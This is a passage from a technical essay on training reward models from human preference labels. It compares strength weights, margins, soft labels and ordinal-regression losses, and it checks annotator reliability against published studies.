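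If stated strength does not predict reliability, and 20.5% of labels are wrong at every strength level, weighting reduces the effective sample size without lowering the share of wrong labels. The weighted data are then as informative as about 287 error-free comparisons, 17% fewer than without weights.

Weighting does worse still if strong labels are unreliable. If the other two error rates stay the same, weighting increases wrong labels' share of the total weight once more than about 35% of strong labels are wrong. By the rough measure that includes the lost sample size, weighting stops helping at about 17%. These thresholds depend on the mix of levels and on the weights, so developers should recompute them from their own relabelled sample.

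### Evidence from preference data

The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is still the most direct evidence. Its repeat rates were 58.6% for "slightly better" and 73.9% for "much better", which by the formula imply error rates of 29% and 15%. These are close to the rates assumed for the lower two levels of the example and well above the 5% assumed for the top level. The true error rates are probably lower, because the researchers counted a second answer of "about the same" as a change.

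Because of this result, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" preferences and left out the other 382. By the same rough measure, all 673 preferences were as informative as about 190 error-free comparisons, and the 291 strong ones as informative as about 140. Discarding weak labels can therefore reduce the total information, even when they are twice as likely to be wrong as strong ones.

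A much larger dataset gives less direct evidence. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and measured how often each agreed with held-out labels for the same quality.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
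| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

This pattern would appear if weak labels were less reliable, but also if every label were correct and similar responses were harder to rank. Agreement of 54.7% could come from a perfect reward model and labels that are wrong 45% of the time, or from a reward model that ranks 56% of the pairs correctly and labels that are wrong 10% of the time. Training may also have strengthened the pattern, because the loss required larger reward gaps for stronger preferences.

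If the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', the label error rate at each level of preference strength is at most the rate at which the model disagrees with the labels. For helpfulness, that rate is 19.3% at the top level and 45.3% at the bottom. This limit doesn't hold where the model has learned the annotators' biases. Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with one another more often on more distinct pairs, which is the relevant comparison here, but they give no figures for it.

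Wang and colleagues report in HelpSteer2-Preference that selecting the closest ratings and applying the rule on spread raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing comparisons whose average rating rounds to zero raised it to 0.878.

Random ratings would score nearly as well after the same filtering. Suppose three people rate every pair by rolling a die with the faces −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 216 possible outcomes, 60 pass the rule on spread, and kappa among those is about 0.83. Removing the outcomes that average zero raises it to 0.86. If the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two, the values are 0.76 and 0.77. The filtered figures are therefore almost no evidence of reliability, and the raw 0.489 is the one to compare with other datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 0.268 for MultiPref, and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's separate helpfulness ratings.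 Raw kappa doesn't replace the relabelling check, because it also falls when two people prefer the same response by different amounts.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran a held-out version of the check on the HelpSteer3 data. For each comparison with at least three ratings, they set one annotator's rating aside and kept the case only if the others all preferred the same response. They then checked whether the held-out annotator agreed, grouping the results by the average strength of the other ratings. Of the 3,236 held-out votes where that average was between 1 and 1.5 on the three-point scale, 96.35% agreed, as did all 3,929 where it was above 1.5.

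Zero reversals in nearly four thousand votes looks too good for human labels, and filtering may explain it. If Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3-Preference as they had filtered its predecessor, the only opposed ratings left in a comparison are −1 and 1. A held-out annotator could then contradict the others only where both sides had answered "slightly better", so every reversal would fall in the lowest group regardless of how the annotators behaved. The counts fit this explanation, since the 2,467 eligible comparisons yielded 7,165 votes, exactly the number expected if each had three ratings and 118 of them split two to one.

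Khorasani and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparisons on which the remaining annotators agree. They also compared each annotator with an aggregate label that included the annotator's own rating. They found 100% agreement at every strength, but set the result aside because the check was not independent.

### Evidence from stated confidence

More researchers have asked annotators how confident they are than how strong their preference is. The two questions differ, since someone can be confident that one response is slightly better. But low confidence and weak preference should often occur together in the near-ties that motivate strength weighting.

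Annotators usually agree more when they are more confident. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents, three annotators each rated their choice on 150 pairs as a guess, a leaning or a certainty. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. A developer with one annotator per comparison would have only one confidence rating for each pair, and so would be less able to tell reliable labels from unreliable ones. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), in which people judged whether a text or an image supports a statement, also reports the highest confidence on items that everyone labelled the same way, though confidence was fairly high on the divisive items too.

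Stated confidence does not always predict agreement, however. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their total confidence was not significantly correlated with the size of their disagreements (correlation −0.09). Checking whether the relationship holds for a new task therefore requires relabelling a sample of that task's data.

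### Annotators who use the scale differently

When annotators are pooled, strength can appear to predict reliability even if it doesn't for any individual annotator. Suppose a careful annotator is wrong 10% of the time at every strength level and calls 80 of 100 preferences strong, while a careless one is wrong 30% of the time at every level and calls 20 of 100 strong. In the pooled data, 14% of strong labels and 26% of weak ones are wrong. Weighting by strength would still help a little, because most strong labels come from the careful annotator, but weighting annotators by their measured accuracy would work better.

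Pooling annotators can also hide a real link between strength and reliability. For example, a careful annotator might call 20 of 100 preferences strong and be wrong on 5% of the strong labels and 15% of the weak ones. A less careful annotator might call 80 of 100 strong and be wrong on 20% of the strong labels and 40% of the weak ones. The pooled error rates are then 17% for strong labels and 20% for weak ones, which makes strength look nearly useless even though each annotator's strong labels are much more reliable than their weak ones.

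The developer should repeat the check for each annotator where there is enough data. If 30 of an annotator's strong preferences are relabelled and 80% of the new labels agree, the agreement rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to catch someone who clicks "much better" at random, but not to rank competent annotators. A project with thousands of annotators can instead group them by vendor, language, or how often they choose the top level.

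Where strength is informative within annotators but not across them, the remedy is to compare each rating only with the same person's other ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues do this with the stated strengths in MultiPref, which they consider inherently noisy and possibly specific to each annotator. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports their caution. In that study, 15 art experts judged 150 Chinese paintings twice, by scoring each one from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The experts' rankings were more similar when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than when based on scores (0.697). Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to people calibrating a numerical scale differently. A strength rating is a score attached to a comparison, so it probably varies more between people than the choice itself.

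### Confident mistakes

An annotator who believes that Schrödinger's cat is about entanglement may rate the wrong explanation "much better", and weighting then triples the influence of the mistake. According to the literature reviewed in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), annotators' confidence is usually a reliable guide, but unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves. Confident mistakes will therefore be most common where annotators know least, for example on specialist medical or programming questions.

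Relabelling by similar people won't expose these mistakes, because the second annotator may well share the misconception and agree. The developer needs to check part of the sample against an outside standard. Some prompts have answers that anyone can verify, such as a calculation or whether a program runs. For others, an expert can judge about a hundred of the strong labels. The developer should then calculate the error rate among strong labels separately for each type of prompt. It might be 5% on everyday requests and 25% on physics. With the weights and the other error rates in the example above, weighting would help on the first and hurt on the second.

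### Disagreement mistaken for error

The relabelling check treats every reversal as evidence of unreliable labels, including reversals that reflect a real difference between people. For example, MultiPref contains a prompt about designing a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response refuses and the other embraces the idea enthusiastically. Two attentive annotators can each call a different response clearly better without either making an error, but the formula will count their disagreement as a sign that strong labels are unreliable.

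Averaging the ratings also hides this disagreement. Ratings of −3, 3 and 3 average 1, or "slightly better", although all three people felt strongly. A developer who weights by the average would give this comparison little weight, even though it may be one of the few where the choice of response matters a great deal to users. Zhang and colleagues found strong preferences on both sides in more than a tenth of the pairs in each of the two datasets they studied, so these pairs are worth flagging from the individual ratings and leaving out of the error estimate.

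Having some annotators label the same comparisons again after a few days helps separate disagreement from error. Suppose annotators agree with themselves 90.5% of the time and with one another 58% of the time. The formula then implies that they mislabel about 5% of comparisons by accident, so most of the apparent 30% error rate between people comes from stable differences. These may be differences in taste, in knowledge or in how people read the guidelines, and only differences in taste are preferences that the reward model should respect.

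Reversals by the same person are better evidence of unreliability, because people rarely change their minds about a response within days. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. One annotator gave 87 points and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers attributed only one case, 2% of the total, to a real change of preference.

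Repeat labels are expensive, but a model could in principle predict which comparisons divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the average and variance of each response's score, then tested whether it could identify MultiPref pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Given one such pair and one other pair, it rated the first as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard Bradley-Terry model and 50% for guessing. It was as accurate as the standard model at predicting which response annotators preferred, but it learned about disagreement from data with four labels per pair.

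## Fixed weights, margins and soft labels

Once a developer knows that stated preference strength predicts reliable labels, they can convert ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" into numbers in the training loss. Each number can be a weight that multiplies the loss and sets how much a comparison counts, a margin that is subtracted from the reward gap and sets how large the gap should be, or a soft label that replaces the original label and sets how confident the model should become. In all three cases, the developer picks the numbers by hand before training starts.

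### The three losses and their gradients

Write g for the reward gap. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is then −log σ(g), with a push of 1 − σ(g).

The strength-weighted loss multiplies everything by a weight w:

loss = −w log σ(g), push = w (1 − σ(g))

Wang and colleagues introduced this loss as scaled Bradley-Terry in HelpSteer2-Preference, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for their three levels. They point out that weighting amounts to sampling the strong comparisons repeatedly, so a "much better" comparison with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three unweighted copies.

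The margin loss subtracts a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(g − m), push = 1 − σ(g − m)

Meta's researchers introduced the margin for Llama 2, using values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the strongest preference level to the weakest, and also tried a set one third as large. The margin shifts the whole curve to the right rather than setting a hard minimum. With m = 3, a gap of 3 still produces a push of 0.5, which the plain loss gives only to a pair the model scores equally. The push falls to 0.05 only when the gap reaches 6.

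The soft-label loss replaces the verdict "this one is better" with a probability p:

loss = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g), push = p − σ(g)

This push can turn negative. Once the model's probability σ(g) exceeds p, further training narrows the gap, so the gap for a single comparison settles at g = log(p / (1 − p)). Under the other losses, training on a single comparison keeps widening the gap, though ever more slowly. Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, used targets from 0.65 to 0.95 for the four levels that Apple's annotators could choose. They found soft labels worked better than a margin loss, but they give no figures for the difference.

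| Stated strength | Weight | Margin | Soft label | Gap at which the soft label comes to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | not used | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Much or significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

A weight and a margin have nearly the same effect on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap g. For large g the plain push is close to e^(−g), and w e^(−g) equals e^(−(g − log w)), so a weight of 3 acts like a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. The two differ on pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide gap, where the plain push is already close to its maximum of 1. A margin can't raise the push above 1, but a weight of 3 triples it.

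Weights and margins also differ in how they affect the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A and that all annotators call the difference large. The plain loss settles at a gap of 0.85, where the model's probability is 70%. Tripling the weight of every label triples the gradients in both directions and leaves the gap at 0.85. With a margin of 3, the gap settles at about 3.3, which would correspond to a probability of 96%. Margins therefore train the model to give strong preferences larger gaps, which weights don't do, but scores trained with margins no longer convert into choice probabilities. Meta's researchers found that margins pushed Llama 2's reward scores apart into two clusters, and they warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

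The simplest option is to drop weak preferences and train on the rest with the plain loss, as Meta later did for Llama 3. This is strength weighting with weights of 0 and 1. In the previous section's example of 1,000 comparisons, dropping the 500 slight preferences would cut the share of wrong labels from 20.5% to 11%. But by the same rough measure, the remaining 500 comparisons would be worth about 304 error-free ones, fewer than the 348 for the full unweighted set.

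Weights of 1, 2 and 3 make the gradients larger on average, as well as shifting emphasis towards strong preferences. If the mean weight is 1.7, as in that example, simple gradient descent takes steps 70% larger, so part of any difference from the plain loss may come from the step size. Dividing all weights by their mean removes the problem. An optimiser such as Adam also largely removes it, because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss and chose 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the plain loss and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the weighted and margin versions.

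### One wrong label under each loss

Suppose a reward model has correctly learned to score the quantum superposition explanation of Schrödinger's cat 2 points above the entanglement one, but an annotator mistakenly labels the entanglement explanation better. The reward gap for this comparison is −2, and training pushes the model towards the annotator's mistake. For weakly and strongly stated preferences, the table compares the size of this push with the push from a correct label on the same pair, where the gap is +2.

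| Loss | Wrong, weak | Wrong, strong | Correct, weak | Correct, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Weights 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| The same weights divided by their mean, 1.7 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Margins 1 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Soft labels 0.65 and 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.83 | −0.23 | 0.07 |
| Weak preferences dropped | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |

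Weighting reduces the effect of weak errors and increases the effect of confident ones. Whether this helps depends on how common each kind of error is, which the relabelling check is meant to measure. If confident errors are rare, wrong labels give the model few pushes of 1.55 and many of 0.52.

Soft labels reduce the push from both weak and strong wrong labels, although for strong ones it falls only from 0.88 to 0.83. A weak wrong label with a target of 0.65 also stops pushing once the entanglement answer is ahead by 0.6, whereas under the plain loss it never stops. But soft labels can also make a correct weak label push the wrong way, as its column in the table shows. When an annotator rightly but hesitantly prefers the superposition answer, the label pulls the gap back from 2 towards 0.6, with a push of −0.23. This would be appropriate if the answers were close in quality, as two photosynthesis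 essays might be, but here they are not.

Experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) fit this pattern. Soft labels reduced how much a reward model learned from incorrect and ambiguous preferences, and the model did better on normal data. Soft labels did not help it tell similar responses apart, but a margin helped slightly, so the researchers combined the two.

Margins don't reduce the effect of either kind of error, although Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) claim in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* that a margin helps to mitigate noisy data. As evidence, they report that training with strengths GPT-4 had assigned to comparisons from HH, a public dataset of human preferences, raised a model's accuracy on the HH test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. This small gain doesn't show that errors did less damage.

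The claim still has some merit. Under the plain loss, a wrong label at this gap pushes as hard as 7 correct ones. With a margin of 3, it pushes only 1.4 times as hard as a correct strong label, because the margin strengthens the correct label's push without weakening the wrong one's. This protects the model only where enough correct labels bear on the same question, and it protects least against an error that most annotators share.

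Qin and colleagues also propose a margin that needs no strength labels. They use the average reward gap in each training batch as the margin for every comparison whose own gap is below that average. Mislabelled pairs tend to have low or negative gaps, so they usually receive the margin. If the batch average is 1, the margin raises the wrong cat label's push from 0.88 to 0.95, while comparisons that the model already ranks well keep the plain loss.

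### When weighting changes which response wins

So far, "wrong" has meant wrong by a standard that everyone would accept on reflection. When people really disagree, weights not only filter noise but can also change which response the reward model learns to favour. Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer response B. The unweighted loss favours A, by 0.6 to 0.4. If slight preferences get a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, the loss favours B, by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

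| Loss | Gap in favour of A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.41 | A |
| Weights 1 and 3 | −0.69 | B |
| Margins 1 and 3 | +0.40 | A |
| Soft labels 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 | B |
| Weak preferences dropped | no limit | B |

The plain loss estimates how many people would choose each response, while the weighted loss estimates something closer to how much people care in total. With weights of 1 and 3, any group larger than a quarter of the population can outweigh the rest if its preferences are strong and everyone else's are weak. Soft labels have the same effect in a milder form, which is easy to overlook because the targets look like ordinary probabilities. Margins hardly change the balance in this example. Dropping weak preferences changes it most, because it removes everyone who preferred A from the data.

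Developers sometimes want a minority's strong preference to outweigh a majority's weak one. Suppose the prompt asks how to clean a bathroom. Response A is friendlier, and response B warns against mixing bleach with ammonia. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer A for its tone and 40% strongly prefer B because they noticed that A lacks the warning, the weighted loss favours B.

Giving strong preferences more weight is undesirable when their strength reflects something other than importance, such as a taste for long answers or a vendor's habit of giving firm ratings. A developer may not want strength to count at all on contested political questions. Annotators who learn that strong ratings count three times also have a reason to exaggerate.

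Most datasets have only one label per pair, so strong and slight preferences usually conflict across comparisons that share features, rather than within a single comparison. Thousands of slight preferences for a friendly tone raise the score for friendliness, while a smaller number of strong preferences for warnings raise the score for warnings. The weights determine how much each feature counts against the other when a new pair of responses differs in both. A developer can check the effect by training one model with weights and one without, listing the held-out pairs on which they choose different responses, and reading a hundred of them. The changed target is probably an improvement if the weighted model mostly chooses the more accurate or safer response, but not if it mostly chooses the longer one.

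### Soft labels as shares of the population

In Liu and colleagues' theory, soft labels leave the target unchanged when they are unbiased in the sense described earlier, meaning that a pair's average label equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. An ordinary binary label meets this condition if the annotator is a random member of the population.

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over many annotators equals the loss on their average label. Any two unbiased scales therefore have the same expected loss for every reward model, and with unlimited data they lead to the same model. With limited data, they differ in noise. If 80% of people prefer the first response, binary labels (0 or 1) have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard deviation falls to 0.24 with the earlier mix of 60% "better" and 40% "same", and to 0.10 on a scale with steps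 of 0.25 if annotators use only the two nearest values.

At the correct gap, the model's probability is 0.8, so binary labels push the model by +0.2 in four cases out of five and by −0.8 in the fifth. Labels of 0.75 and 1 push it by −0.05 and +0.2. The pushes average zero with either kind of label, but they vary much more with binary labels. If a pair has only one binary label, there is a one in five chance that its only push is −0.8.

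Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem by noting that tossing a biased coin can convert a finer label into a binary one. A label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The binary label is unbiased, but the toss adds noise and no information, so a binary dataset is a degraded copy of a finer one. They use this to prove that the Rademacher complexity with finer labels is never higher than with binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise on a dataset of a given size, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee on how much worse a model can do on new data than in training. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement, and it compares guarantees rather than actual errors. There is also no improvement if annotators use only the two ends of a five-level scale, because their labels are then binary.

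To measure the effect, the researchers took a public set of about 80,000 comparisons and replaced its labels with probabilities from a strong existing reward model with 27 billion parameters. They rounded these probabilities to two, three or five levels, using unbiased random rounding. They trained two small language models on each version, five times each, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same source and on RewardBench for out-of-distribution performance.

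| Labels | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, five-level labels beat binary ones by 4.3 points for the Llama model and 3.5 for the Gemma model, far more than the variation between runs. On held-out pairs from the same source, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from adding a middle level, since going from three levels to five added less than a point for one model and nothing for the other.

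This experiment tests the theorem cleanly, but it is weak evidence of what human strength ratings would achieve. The labels came from a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels transferred more of that model's knowledge to the models trained on them. Liu and colleagues connect their theory to this technique, known as knowledge distillation. A human annotator's rating of "slightly better" doesn't give as precise an estimate of preference strength as the reward model's labels did.

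Human ratings can also be biased in Liu and colleagues' sense, even when every annotator is honest and attentive. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer A and 30% slightly prefer B, and the developer codes these answers as 0.75 and 0.25. The average label is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, not 0.70. The split in annotators' own preferences already reflects how much people disagree, and the soft labels count that disagreement a second time. As a result, the reward gap converges to 0.41 instead of 0.85. The bias is worse in the earlier example with a strong minority, where 60% of people prefer A but the average label is 0.47. Annotators could produce unbiased labels on such a scale only by estimating what others would choose, as Liu and colleagues propose.

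A biased label can still be useful. The true share of people who prefer a recipe without a spelling mistake is close to 100%, so an unbiased label would train the model to give the two versions enormously different scores. If an annotator calls the corrected recipe slightly better, the label is 0.75 and the score gap is about 1.1. If the annotator calls a recipe without poison "much better" than one with it, the gap is 2.9. The 0.75 label badly underestimates how many people prefer the corrected recipe, but the gaps at least rank the two improvements correctly by how much they matter, which the plain loss could not have done. A developer should decide whether the scores are meant to predict people's choices or to measure how much improvements matter, because Liu and colleagues' theorem supports only the first use.

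### Near-certain preferences

Strong preferences raise a further difficulty, which concerns comparisons that nobody has labelled. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how a Bradley-Terry model's prediction for one pair depends on the probabilities it has learned for others. In their example, 99% of people prefer response A to C, 2% prefer C to B, and the data contain no comparison of A with B. Reward gaps add up, so the model works out the missing preference from the other two:

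gap(A, B) = gap(A, C) + gap(C, B) = 4.60 − 3.89 = 0.70

This corresponds to a 67% chance of preferring A. Now suppose the model's estimate of the first probability is off by about one percentage point. If it learns 98.01% instead of 99%, the gap between A and C is 3.90 and the prediction for A over B falls to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the gap is 9.21 and the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995). Two reward models that agree almost perfectly on the training data can therefore make very different predictions about a new pair.

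This is because small changes in probability near 1 correspond to large changes in the gap. Raising the probability from 98.01% to 99.99% reduces dissent from one person in 50 to one in 10,000. With a single label on the pair, that change lowers the plain loss by only 0.02, so training does little to push the model toward one value over the other. Incidental features of the run, such as the order of the data or the learning rate, can then determine how large the gap becomes.

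Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers can either model dominant preferences faithfully and accept fragile predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences to gain robustness. They suggest that fidelity may be the better choice for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and robustness for a general-purpose one. They also prove that models of full rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive, though such rankings cost more to collect.

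Soft labels take the second side of this trade-off. A target of 0.95 holds the reward gap near 2.9, where an error of one percentage point in a learned probability can move the predicted probability for an unseen comparison by at most about 5 points. At a learned probability of 99%, the maximum is about 25 points. A margin of 3 has the opposite effect because it keeps widening the gap until it reaches around 6, where the maximum is about 100 points. Weights lie in between. They don't raise the final gap when opinions are divided, but they push undisputed strong preferences towards certainty sooner.

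The researchers tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their synthetic data consisted of questions about which of two animals the model preferred. They fixed one preference at 99%, varied a second from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and left out the third. The trained models' preference for the omitted pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings occurred where the theory predicts none, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment therefore shows that such jumps happen, but it is weaker evidence that near-certain preferences cause them.

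"Strong" in this work means nearly unanimous, which isn't the same as a large stated strength. The sensitivity appears only when changes are measured in probabilities, while an error of 1 in one pair's reward gap shifts the other pair's predicted gap by exactly 1. Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, so the concern is that the data don't determine the size of large gaps. A developer could check how serious this is by training the same reward model from several random seeds and comparing the gaps it gives to strong pairs.

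### Whether weights lose their effect

Research on image and text classifiers raises a more basic doubt about weighting. When a model is too small to fit all its training data, the weights determine which examples it gets wrong. But a large network can often fit every example, in which case the weights may have no effect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The heavier class dominated the predictions early in training, but this effect had mostly gone after many passes through the data. Seventeen networks trained with different class weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average. Networks trained with the same class weights but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time, so changing the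 weights affected the predictions no more than changing the seed did. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is the closest of their tests to training a reward model.

The shape of the logistic loss explains why. Tripling a weight has the same effect on a well-ranked pair as subtracting 1.1 from its gap. That is a large change when typical gaps are around 1 or 2, but a negligible one if training continues until every pair has a gap of 10 or 20. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a version of this for linear models. If the model can classify every training example correctly, it converges to the same solution under any weights, and the weights affect only how quickly it does so. If some examples contradict one another, the weights still affect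 the solution on that part of the data.

The second half of that result matters most here, since preference labels often contradict one another. The convergence in the first half is also extremely slow. The distance to the final solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Reward models don't train for nearly that long. Meta, for instance, trained its Llama 2 reward models for a single pass through the data, because longer training led to overfitting. Over one or two passes through noisy labels, weights of 1 to 3 should still have most of their effect, though this is an inference from classifiers and linear theory, as none of these experiments involved a reward model.

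Xu and colleagues found that training converges faster when the weights are larger for examples near the boundary between the classes, which are the hardest to classify. Strength weighting does the reverse, because strong preferences are usually the easy pairs. If the labels were clean, the finding would be a reason to weight weak preferences more. But in human-labeled data, the pairs near the boundary include most of the near-ties and a large share of the errors, and faster convergence doesn't help if the model learns the wrong preferences. The case for strength weighting therefore again depends on how much less reliable the weak labels are.

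Byrd and Lipton found that when the effect of the weights fades, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, restores some of it, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty because the weights' influence then depends on an unrelated setting. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading to the loss rather than the size of the network. The gradient of a logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, and losses whose gradient shrinks more slowly, as a power of the gap, let the weights keep their influence. For a reward model, stopping training early is simpler than adding a penalty or changing the loss.

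A developer can check for this problem by tracking the share of training comparisons that the model ranks as labelled. If it approaches 100%, the model has memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones, and weights can do little about it. If weighted and unweighted reward models disagree on held-out pairs no more often than two unweighted models trained with different random seeds, the weights have had no detectable effect, and any difference in benchmark scores is probably noise.

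### Choosing the numbers

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of the three losses comes from a model of how people assign ratings. The Bradley-Terry loss follows from an assumption about how people choose, but no comparable assumption leads to a margin of 2 or a weight of 3, so developers have to pick these values by intuition or by trying several. They have to do so again if a project moves from three levels to five or redefines "better".

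The objection is weaker for weights than for margins. If labels at a given level are wrong with probability e, the best weights in the simple voting model of the previous section are proportional to 1 − 2e. The error rates come from the relabelling check, and rates of 30%, 15% and 5% give weights in the ratio 1 : 1.75 : 2.25. The weights don't need to be very precise either, since the conventional 1, 2 and 3 did almost as well as the best weights in that example.

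Margins can't be set from error rates, which measure how often people reverse a label, not whether "much better" should mean a gap of 1 or of 3. For soft labels, the same error rates give targets of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, very close to Apple's, if each target is 1 − e, the chance that a single label is right. But those targets discount twice for the same errors, for the reason given above, and at the lowest level they shrink the gap from 0.85 to about 0.32. The targets are still in the right order, so they may work well in practice, but their resemblance to measured error rates doesn't make them correct probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between levels during training instead, along with the scores.

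## Losses that learn the spacing or the order of strength levels

Error rates from relabelling can't show how far apart the strength levels are, or whether annotators use them the same way. Two newer losses require fewer assumptions about this. Ordinal regression learns the boundaries between levels from the data. ResponseRank uses only the order of the strengths, and only among comparisons whose strengths can be meaningfully ranked against each other.

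### Learning where each level begins

Statisticians use ordinal regression for ordered categories such as star ratings. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to preference strength by treating a rating as a noisy reading of the reward gap. In their model, thresholds separate the ranges that correspond to each strength level, and the annotator picks the level whose range contains the gap plus a random error.

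Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones at −0.5, −1.5 and −3. A reading between −0.5 and 0.5 is then a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is "slightly better", one from 1.5 to 3 is "better", and anything above 3 is "much better". If the errors follow a logistic distribution and the true gap is g, the reading falls below a threshold t with probability σ(t − g). The probability of a level with lower threshold a and upper threshold b is therefore

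P(level) = σ(b − g) − σ(a − g)

where the first term is 1 for the highest level and the second is 0 for the lowest. The loss is −log P(level), and differentiating it gives a push on the gap of σ(a − g) + σ(b − g) − 1.

If a reward model scores the superposition explanation of Schrödinger's cat 2 points above the entanglement one, the probability of "better" is σ(1) − σ(−0.5) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. The table covers all seven levels. A positive push widens the gap between the two scores.

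| Label for the superposition answer | Probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.27 | 1.31 | +0.73 |
| Better | 0.35 | 1.04 | +0.11 |
| Slightly better | 0.20 | 1.63 | −0.44 |
| Tie | 0.11 | 2.24 | −0.74 |
| Slightly worse | 0.05 | 3.07 | −0.89 |
| Worse | 0.02 | 3.79 | −0.96 |
| Much worse | 0.01 | 5.01 | −0.99 |

For the top level, the formula reduces to −log σ(g − 3), the margin loss with a margin of 3, except that training sets the margin. The middle levels behave more like soft labels, because their gradient falls to zero halfway between each level's two thresholds. For a pair labelled "better", this happens at a gap of 2.25.

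Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. To keep the thresholds in order, Afsharrad and colleagues write each one as the previous one plus a positive number. They also give the thresholds a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times that of the reward model.

The thresholds in the example are symmetric. The researchers prove that they must be if swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the gap and the direction of the label. Symmetry leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six, and the symmetric version usually did better in their experiments. The condition on swapping fails if annotators favour whichever response they read second, as they may have done in HelpSteer2-Preference. Six free thresholds could account for this bias if the data still record which response came second.

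### Contradictory labels and runaway thresholds

This loss does not reduce the effect of wrong labels. If an annotator wrongly calls the entanglement answer slightly better, the push towards the mistake is 0.89, about the same as the 0.88 under the plain loss. If the annotator wrongly calls it much better, the push is 0.99. As with margins, the only protection is the stronger push from correct "much better" labels.

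Contradictory labels also affect the scale of the scores. Doubling every score and threshold keeps each gap in the same range but moves it further from the edges, while the random error stays the same size. The loss therefore falls for any comparison the model places in its labelled range. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model does this for every training comparison, scaling everything up always lowers the loss, so the thresholds grow without limit. For a comparison in the wrong range, the loss instead grows in proportion to the scale.

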